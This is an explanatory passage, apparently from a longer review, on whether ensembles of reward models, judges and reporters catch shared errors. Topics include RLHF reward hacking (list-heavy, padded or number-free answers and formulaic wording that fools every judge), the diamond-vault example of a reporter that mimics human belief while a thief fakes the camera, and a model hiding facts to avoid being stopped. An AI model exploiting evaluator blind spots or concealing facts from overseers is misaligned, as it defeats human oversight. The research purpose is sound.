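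The limit holds only if the builder chooses the rule for accepting answers before looking at the sample, which was not done in the Pap smear example. The checkers also must not share the ensemble's mistakes, so they can't include the person whose systematic label errors the members learned. The limit applies only to inputs like those sampled, and does not cover new equipment, a different share of malignant cases or an attacker who searches for unanimous errors.

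A sample with no errors is also weak evidence about small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the agreed inputs, 300 checks include about 15 of its members, and zero errors among 15 is compatible with a residual error as high as 18%. Finding no errors in 300 checks from that group alone would lower the limit to 1%, but the builder would first have to know that the group matters.

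## What happens when a system is trained to please the ensemble?

Training a system to score well with an ensemble changes the inputs the ensemble scores, so a residual error measured before training no longer applies. The system learns to produce whatever the ensemble rates highly, including answers that all members overrate, so unanimous errors become more common than on ordinary inputs.

### From comparisons to rewards

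A reward model scores the outputs of another model. Developers use one when no program can check the answer, for instance to decide which of two summaries is better. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a language model with one added output, the score r, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

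1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the score. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before RLHF. Without such a penalty, a model can end up writing gibberish that earns high scores.

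### Why selection finds overrated answers

A score is the answer's quality plus an error. The answer with the highest score among many tends to have both high quality and a large positive error, even if the errors average zero over all answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves a limit on the effect. If the system picks the best of K answers by the judges' average score, the expected amount by which that score overstates the answer's quality is at most

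√(2v ln K),

where v measures how widely the error in the average score varies between answers. The limit assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a bell-shaped distribution. It also leaves out any error that raises every answer to a prompt equally, because such an error doesn't change which answer wins.

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the system picks the answer with the highest average score out of 64. On average, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most 2.9 with one judge and 1.3 with five judges whose errors are independent. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.2 with five judges and 2.0 with an unlimited number. If the errors are normally distributed and don't depend on quality, with the same variance and correlation throughout, the judges disagree no more about the selected answer than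 about the others, so their disagreement gives no warning that the score is too high.

Some errors come from having too little data. Rashidinejad and Tian (*Sail into the Headwind*, 2024) consider a poor answer that appears in only one comparison. If it is one point worse than its rival, a person still prefers it 27% of the time, and training may treat it as a good answer. They prove that, with a probability of at least about 10%, this can make several methods lose more than 0.15 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. These methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and can fail even when the final model stays close to the starting one. Ensemble members that all train on that comparison would learn from the same misleading preference.

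### What gets past the cautious rules

A builder can combine the members' scores in ways that penalize disagreement. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Off topic, one member fooled | 1 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
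| Padded, all members fooled | 1 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Given only the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one and the three cautious rules pick the sound one. When the padded answer is added, all four rules pick it.

Such an answer may be rare, but the search selects for it. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw that makes every ensemble member overrate them so much that a flawed answer always outscores an unflawed one.

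| Answers sampled per prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers with the flaw | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

RLHF can go further than best-of-n because it also makes the flawed answers more common. But a model has to come across a flaw in the reward during training before it can exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against a single judge with known biases. With some biases, the judge's reward kept climbing while a reward without the bias fell or levelled off. The models never exploited other biases, perhaps because the behaviour those biases favoured was rare in their answers.

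### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

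The reward models learned from people's comparisons in two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. In the third, summarising news articles without adding anything false, they learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones correctly predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed when a system used their scores to select answers. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't.

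The reward models also gave inflated scores to the summaries they selected. Best-of-64 selection raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the reward model that did the selecting. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 on other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 2.35 on models with different pretraining seeds. The models with different seeds therefore showed only about three-quarters of the apparent gain, and even they may share some of the selecting model's errors.

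Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained model, while those of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining seeds. They combined scores using the four rules in the invented example above. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so two members could fit the data equally well with different zero points, which would make the lowest of their scores meaningless. They therefore added a training term that pulled the scores for each pair of answers toward a sum of zero.

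The next table shows how often the chosen Reddit summary beat one from the original model, with the largest reward models and best-of-64 selection. With a single reward model, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time.

| Way of combining scores | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
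| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The pretrain ensemble removed about a third of the single model's losses, and the fine-tune ensemble about a seventh. The cautious rules did no better than the mean here, except that some did slightly better with the smallest reward models. A pretrain ensemble needs five pretraining runs instead of one.

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, to judge which summary won. It had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it could count a shared mistake as a win. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google model that hadn't seen those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models by PaLM 2's judgments, but there were more cases in which further RLHF made the answers worse.

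RLHF showed the limits of ensembles more clearly than best-of-n, because it moves the model's answers further. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty tenfold (λ from 0.1 to 0.01) lowered the average score that the larger T5 model gave the summaries. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with a fine-tune ensemble that averaged scores, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensemble's results kept improving by this measure.

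### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

A good win rate doesn't rule out shared errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the trained models' answers had come to differ from both the original model's answers and the comparison data. They found five such changes, and averaging the scores of pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models prevented none of them.

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant answers in the comparison data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After RLHF against the ensemble, the share rose to about 50%. Training against the members one at a time gave a similar result for three of the five.
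- **Length and copying.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and a measure of how much text they copied from the post also doubled. In the comparison data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- **Missing numbers.** News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained far fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out a figure can't get it wrong, and every member rewarded that.

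No people rated these outputs, and a list or a longer summary can be a good answer. But the comparison data gave no reason to use six times as many lists, and the changes in length and copying were far larger than its small preferences justified.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to where training pushes the answers. Ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF moves answers away from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, as the ensemble members in an earlier section did when they all continued a trend. For example, if preferred summaries are slightly longer on average, every reward model can learn that longer is better, and none was trained on summaries long enough to show when that stops being true.

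### Reward models also disagree more after training

The same study explains why ensembles help at all. Every 2,000 steps during RLHF, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Training had produced summaries that some reward models overrated and others didn't, and averaging the models' scores lowers the reward for such summaries.

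Disagreement among ensemble members can rise during training while their shared errors also grow, because the two involve different features of an answer. Members may disagree about whether an odd phrase is good and still all favour longer answers. Penalising disagreement lowers the reward for answers with odd phrases but not for long ones, so the trained model may learn to write too much while the members agree closely on how to score its answers.

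### Three studies, three verdicts

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They borrowed a synthetic setup from earlier work, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. The gold model labels the comparisons that train smaller reward models, and its scores count as the true quality of the results. In half of the experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human raters disagree.

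Their ensembles had five members, which differed only in the random start of the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared the mean with two cautious rules: the lowest score, and the mean minus a constant times the variance between members. With best-of-n selection from as many as 12,500 answers, the gold score never fell under either cautious rule, but it did fall under the mean when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In RLHF, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

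With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Because the penalty rewards low variance, a small final variance isn't independent evidence that the answers are good.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement shows where a reward model is wrong. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model to compare summaries, and measured error as the distance from the predictions of a model trained on the full set of human comparisons. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. Having people label the examples on which members disagreed most was no better than having them label random examples. Gleave and Irving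 suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

| | Gleave and Irving | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | people's choices, or an oracle's | a gold model's choices, some flipped at random | people's choices, or labels for factual accuracy |
| What varied between members | output layer, weighting of examples | output layer, order of examples | fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
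| Pressure on the ensemble | none | best of up to 12,500, and RLHF | best of up to 64, and RLHF |
| Standard of quality | people's choices, or the oracle | the same gold model | two larger models, and inspection of the answers |
| Verdict | disagreement is a weak guide to error | cautious rules nearly eliminate the problem | ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it |

The source of the labels probably explains most of the gap between the two later studies. In the synthetic setup, the gold model both labels the data and scores the result, so the only label errors are random flips, which averaging can cancel. Human comparisons can contain small, consistent preferences, such as one for longer summaries, that training can exaggerate. The gold model would also score an answer that exploits its own weaknesses as an improvement, so its scores can't reveal a fault it shares with the smaller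 models.

Reward model size may also matter. Coste and colleagues' main results used reward models of 44 million parameters, compared with at least 220 million in Eisenstein and colleagues' later study. Small models trained on noisy labels probably vary more by chance, so an ensemble has more random error to cancel. Diversity doesn't explain why Coste and colleagues' results were more favourable, since their ensemble members all shared a pretrained model, and this was the weaker of the two designs that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

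Gleave and Irving's result is compatible with both. They never trained a system against their ensemble, and averaging can remove errors even when disagreement doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The later tests support their suspicion about shared pretraining, since pretrain ensembles did better. But the lists and long summaries appeared with pretrain ensembles too, so changing the pretraining seed isn't enough to prevent them.

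### Averaging since then

Later work has mostly confirmed that averaging helps when members' errors differ. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a similar synthetic setup but reduced the ensemble's computing requirements by giving one reward model three output layers. The gold score fell less than with a single reward model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trains models to fill in missing parts of images, got its best results by averaging the preferences of different reward models. The paper suggests that averaging cancels the models' separate biases.

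*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a reward model also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on the starting model's answers. It derives how quickly an average of reward models becomes close enough as members are added. But the average keeps any error that the members share.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared four-member ensembles with a single reward model made by merging several specialised copies of its internal layers. They used each in RLHF and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. Policies trained with the merged model generally scored higher than those trained with the ensembles, but their scores still peaked and then fell. The larger model had been trained on the same comparisons, so this test couldn't detect a bias in them. Fu and Xue note that methods for combining reward models remain vulnerable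 when the models share biases.

### Four evaluators and grade-school mathematics

A mathematics test needs no separate standard of quality, because each question has a known answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics questions described earlier, without showing it the answers. After each attempt, an evaluator model read the solution and was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

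When Rentschler and Roberts trained a model using itself as the evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as it did with the true answers. When they kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

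The researchers then used four evaluators: the model itself, and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, which drops sharply when even one evaluator disagrees. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K again collapsed late in training while the average reward kept climbing. The model had again found templates that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong solutions.

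Three of the four evaluators came from other developers, but their different training did not prevent a shared bias toward confident wording. The evaluators were small models with no further training, and larger ones may be harder to fool. In a separate test, giving a single evaluator some true answers helped more than adding three evaluators had. Showing it the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the decline.

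### When every judge underrates the same answers

Judges can also share doubts about correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

A lenient judge accepted many wrong answers, so its students didn't learn to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that threshold, a Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave the answer a 96% chance of being right.

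The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the Llama student had answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the student refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, though none had appeared in training. It still named almost all capitals of present-day states. To test whether the rejections caused the refusals, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. The student refused to name 31% of the unseen capitals with none of the twelve answers rejected, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected.

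A panel of judges had almost the same effect as a single judge. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges, all from different developers, also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two student models trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had named correctly before training.

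Some errors by a judge don't spread this way. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, its student memorised that answer for that question, but this hardly affected its answers to new questions. Judges accepted their own students' wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. A judge's bias did carry over when it depended on something the student could recognise in a new question or in the form of its own answer. Students trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, which fits the lists and doubled summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

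The students still knew the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama students gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals they had refused. The usual measures would not have revealed the loss, because students of the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students that abstained equally often but whose grader rejected answers at random.

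## Are the errors that matter most for AI alignment the ones that disagreement misses?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Some of the failures that worry alignment researchers most would look like success to the people checking, and there are several arguments that every member of an ensemble would approve of them too. Experiments support the premises of only some of these arguments.

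### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People rate predicted videos, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose video should get the best rating.

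Many sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If the actions replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, the video looks perfect. Yet the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly.

One way to get this information is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it stays honest in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's representation of the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

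| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | yes |

The training data can't include correct labels for the last row, because the people who write the labels are fooled too. An ensemble of human simulators would agree in every row and be wrong only in the last.

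### Why every reporter might be a simulator

An ensemble fails here only if training produces the simulator nearly every time. Human mistakes are one reason it might. In the compression view of training described earlier, a learner minimises the length of its rule plus the total number of bits in the labels that the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose people label a million examples and get 0.1% of them wrong in a way that the simulator can predict. The translator can account for how often people err but not for which labels are wrong, so it leaves about 0.0114 bits per label unexplained, or 11,400 bits in total. The simulator leaves none. Training would favour the translator only if its rule were at least 11,400 bits shorter.

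Christiano and colleagues regard such mistakes as the easier obstacle. Training could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and an AI critic could point out the person's possible mistakes. Reducing the number of examples the reporter needs also raises the acceptable error rate. If 10,000 examples are enough, the error rate only has to be well below one in 10,000.

They worry more about the case with perfect labels, because then the two reporters fit the data equally well and the outcome depends on which rule training tends to produce. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, which may take a longer rule as the predictor grows. For a large enough predictor, the simulator could be the simpler rule.

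Building each reporter on a different predictor may not help. A translator is specific to one predictor and produces nonsense with another, but a simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many predictors. If several predictors forecast the same faked video, their simulators all answer that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues look for any imaginable case in which a training method would fail, and they ran no experiments. They say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. The closest measured evidence is that, in weak-to-strong training, students copied their supervisors' mistakes when those mistakes were easy to predict.

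### Search, new situations and shared aims

Unanimous errors may also become more common because a system searches for approval. In the vault, suppose the system considers a million plans and accepts only those that all five reporters approve, which removes plans that fool only some of them. If 1,000 plans really protect the diamond and ten fool every reporter, about 1% of the approved plans are bad. If the task is so hard that only ten plans really work, half of the approved plans are bad, even though the reporters are no worse. This argument assumes that the search can reach the plans that fool everyone. Some experiments support it, since models trained against panels of reward models and other evaluators found answers that all or most of the members overrated.

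Another argument is that the worst failures will happen in situations no member has met. That is true of the vault by design, because the reporter's training cases come from a weak AI system whose actions people can follow. But members don't always agree on unfamiliar inputs, as an earlier section explained. If chance decided between the translator and the simulator, an ensemble would probably contain both, and they would disagree about the faked video.

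Models with similar training may also share goals. Suppose training leaves a model with a goal of its own, and the model hides facts that would lead people to stop it. A second model with the same goal would have the same reason to hide those facts, even if the two never communicated. This argument assumes that training produces such goals and that they are alike from one run to the next.

The evidence that related models resemble each other is about their answers, not their aims. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a language model related to the other, gave the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both missed. Shared developer, architecture, size and accuracy explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models matched, so much of the resemblance has other causes, even for exam answers.

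### Listening to the most alarmed member

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless recommend ensembles for practical use. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as a problem if any one of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely become something like a human simulator, which wouldn't report a trick that people can't see. One report of tampering is therefore better evidence than the other reporters' failure to report it.

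This rule needs only one reporter that detects the problem. If 10% of training runs produce a direct translator, five reporters will include at least one 41% of the time, and fifty will 99.5% of the time. If only 0.1% of runs do, fifty reporters will include one 4.9% of the time. Christiano and colleagues would therefore vary as much as possible, including the network design, the labellers, the care taken over each label, and the penalties that favour simple or fast reporters.

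Adding reporters also causes more false alarms. If each reporter wrongly objects to 2% of harmless plans, independently of the others, five reporters block 10% of them and fifty block 64%. The reasoning also fails if training rewards alarms, or rewards reporters for differing from one another, because an alarm may then have nothing to do with tampering.

Christiano and colleagues think that this and their other practical measures could plausibly work for straightforward cases like the vault. But they think the same measures will almost certainly fail for large models that learn to do their own optimisation, including models with aims of their own.

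### Models that fail differently

Some harmful behaviour varies a great deal between models. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared five models and found that the regions of harmful behaviour overlapped by 48% to 69% between any two of them, and that some regions were common to all five.

Errors also vary in severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors of open-weight language models by severity. Models with the same accuracy differed about tenfold in their expected number of catastrophic errors per million questions. That difference limits how many of these errors two models can share. If one model makes 100 catastrophic errors on a million questions and another makes ten on the same questions, the second gives a right or less harmful answer to at least 90 of the 100 questions, so comparing the two models' answers would show a difference in those cases.

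Severe errors also have different causes from mild ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications, while 14% of the most severe were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. Disagreement might catch fabrications especially well, because there are many ways to invent a detail and two models would seldom invent the same one. That is a guess, and it wouldn't hold if the models had learned the same false story from the same text.

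Severity here means how serious a false statement is, not whether a system works against its users. Other tendencies, like the gender stereotypes in the BERT models described earlier, can vary in strength between training runs but have the same direction in every run.

### What researchers have measured about harmful errors

Most measured unanimous errors are wrong answers to exam questions. Newer work measures the same kind of error more carefully. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses graduate science questions. For each pair of models, it estimates from the remaining models how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway, so that two models don't seem alike just because they both chose an unusually tempting wrong option. A correction like this would be just as useful for harmful errors.

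More direct evidence on harm comes from medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical questions, and counted high-risk errors separately. These errors clustered in a few questions, on which many models chose the same harmful answer. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On the worst one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 made a high-risk error.

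On those 15 questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. If we drew five models at random, all five would make such an error 3% of the time on the question where 18 models did, and 85% of the time on the question where 33 did. A small panel would therefore usually disagree on the first question but usually fail together on the second.

Giving the models better information didn't remove the pattern. The researchers tested the models in six setups, some of which supplied relevant evidence or let the models look it up. Several questions still had an average high-risk error rate above 60% across the six setups.

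This shows that many models can share dangerous errors, but not that they share them more often than mild ones. Ranking questions by their high-risk error rate puts the most widely shared errors at the top. To compare dangerous and mild errors, researchers would need to measure how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer in each case, on questions of similar difficulty. The clinical errors also seem to be ordinary mistakes about medicine, so they provide no evidence about hidden tampering or shared aims.

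### Guarantees when a correct member has weight

A third position, between trusting and distrusting agreement, is that agreement is safe if one of the models being compared is correct. This extends the second section's proof, in which the ensemble contains every rule that fits the data, to data that are partly random.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a system that learns to act as a person would and hands the decision back to the person when its models disagree. It starts with a list of possible models of the person and gives each a weight. Whenever the person acts, it raises the weight of the models that gave that action a high probability. Then it proceeds as follows:

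1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and choose the action with that probability.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

If one model gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the system goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10% of the time and asks the person the other 30%. If the models agree exactly, it never asks.

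The main assumption is that the list contains the person's true way of acting. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%. The system also questions the person less often over time, and an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the system in charge.

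These bounds are too loose to use in practice. The sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

(A / α³) × (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the numbers above, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the system could ask the person at every step for longer than anyone could wait. The bound on bad events is no better. In this example it exceeds 100%, even for a single step, unless the event's probability with the person in charge is below roughly 10 to the power of minus 1.6 million. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better bound exists.

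In a small simulation, the system did far better than its bounds guaranteed. It imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, each of whom leaves once the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The list contained about half a million models. No client left in 20 runs of 32,768 steps. The system asked for help about 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation.

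Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to blocking dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that all fit the data, and one unknown member is right. If the members' estimates of harm are averaged, the others can outvote that member. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this because it is never below the true probability of harm.

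The following numbers are invented.

| Theory | Weight given the data | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.2%, so a rule that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one. If C is right, that is a serious mistake. The cautious rule keeps theories the same way the imitation system does and uses their highest estimate. It keeps C and blocks the action when α is 4%, but drops C and allows the action when α is 10%.

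Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is at least as large as the true probability of harm at every step. This holds even if the system's own actions change the data it sees.

They tested the rule on a simulated game with ten actions in which a reward that is too high causes an explosion and ends the game. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment shows how much reward caution gives up when that condition holds. With α close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α close to one, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the danger of actions that were harmful half the time. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, where the rule is very cautious.

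### Is there a correct member?

The guarantees fail if no theory on the list is right about the case at hand. Without C in the table above, the highest estimate falls to 2%, so the cautious rule allows an action that causes harm 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often infeasible to make a list that contains the truth, and that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it.

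Bengio and colleagues discuss the case where data are drawn independently from one source and the true theory is not among the candidates. The weight then concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. A theory can predict ordinary data very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, because the disaster hardly affects the fit.

A trained ensemble is much further from satisfying the premise than these theoretical systems, because it contains so few of the plausible theories. It also needs a member that is correct on the input in question, and none of the 34 models answered the worst clinical question correctly.

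Even a correct theory on the list may not keep its weight. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories about a system's data on harm. In one, the harm signal appears when harm occurs, and in the other, it appears when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same ambiguity.

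Here the cautious rule has an advantage over a vote. If α is small enough, the rule very probably keeps both theories while the sensors work. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with them if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But if one attempt succeeds, the sensors record no harm when harm has occurred, and the data now favour the wrong theory. The true theory may lose enough weight for the rule to drop it.

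Bengio and colleagues list further open problems. Exact weights are impractical to compute, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Panels of reward models also fail under this kind of search for errors, and a guarantee that assumes exact weights doesn't protect against it.

### Weighing severity against detectability

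Counting the errors that an ensemble catches can overstate its value if the errors it misses are the severe ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 are mild and cause one unit of harm each, and ten are severe and cause 1,000 units each. Disagreement flags 60% of the mild errors but only 10% of the severe ones, and people correct everything it flags. Alternatively, people could check a random half of all outputs and correct every error they find.

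| Check | Mild errors left | Severe errors left | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 | 10,990 |
| Disagreement only | 396 | 9 | 9,396 |
| Random half only | 495 | 5 | 5,495 |
| Disagreement, then a random half of the unflagged outputs | 198 | 4.5 | 4,698 |

Disagreement alone catches 59.5% of the errors but removes only 14.5% of the harm. It is still worth using if comparing the models' answers takes little effort, because adding it to the random checks lowers the harm from 5,495 to 4,698. But if people treat unflagged answers as safe and stop the random checks, the harm rises to 9,396, even though the ensemble works as before.

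The result depends on how often disagreement flags severe errors. In this example, disagreement alone does better than randomly checking half the outputs only if it flags at least 49% of severe errors. On the 15 worst clinical questions, random panels of five models would have disagreed between 15% and 97% of the time, assuming that all the models that made a high-risk error on a question chose the same answer.

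## What can find an error that every member shares?

Builders can expose an error that every member shares by adding a model that doesn't make the same error, or by using a check whose result doesn't depend on what the models have learned. They can get such a model by training for differences or by bringing one in from elsewhere. Checking answers directly usually takes more work, so builders have to choose which answers to check.

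### Training a member on what the others ignored

Morwani and colleagues proved that simple networks rely on the easiest feature, and they also propose a way to make a second network use others. They train a small network on the features of a frozen pretrained one and find the few directions in those features that the small network relies on. They then remove those directions from every training example and train a second network on what remains. On the datasets their proof covers, the second network uses only the coordinates the first one ignores.

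The separation is weaker on real images. For each pair of networks, the next table gives the share of the better network's mistakes that the other network avoids.

| Images | Two networks trained separately | Second network trained without the first one's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, two classes | 4% | 21% |
| Everyday objects, ten classes | 7% | 11% |
| Waterbirds | 3% | 15% |
| A digit above a car or truck | 0% | 6% |

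Even in the best case, the two networks shared 79% of these mistakes. Both used the same pretrained network, so neither could use a feature that network had never learned.

### Penalising agreement on unlabelled inputs

Another approach trains the second model to contradict the first on inputs that nobody has labelled. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the two models give A the probabilities p₁ and p₂ on an input x. If each model drew its answer at random from its probabilities, the answers would differ with probability

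D(x) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

After training the first model normally, D-BAT trains the second to minimise

Σ loss(x, y) + α Σ (−ln D(x)),

where the first sum runs over the labelled training examples and the second over the unlabelled inputs. The number α sets how much disagreement counts. If the first model gives A 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives it 90%, 0.69 when the second gives it 50%, and 0.20 when the second gives it 10%.

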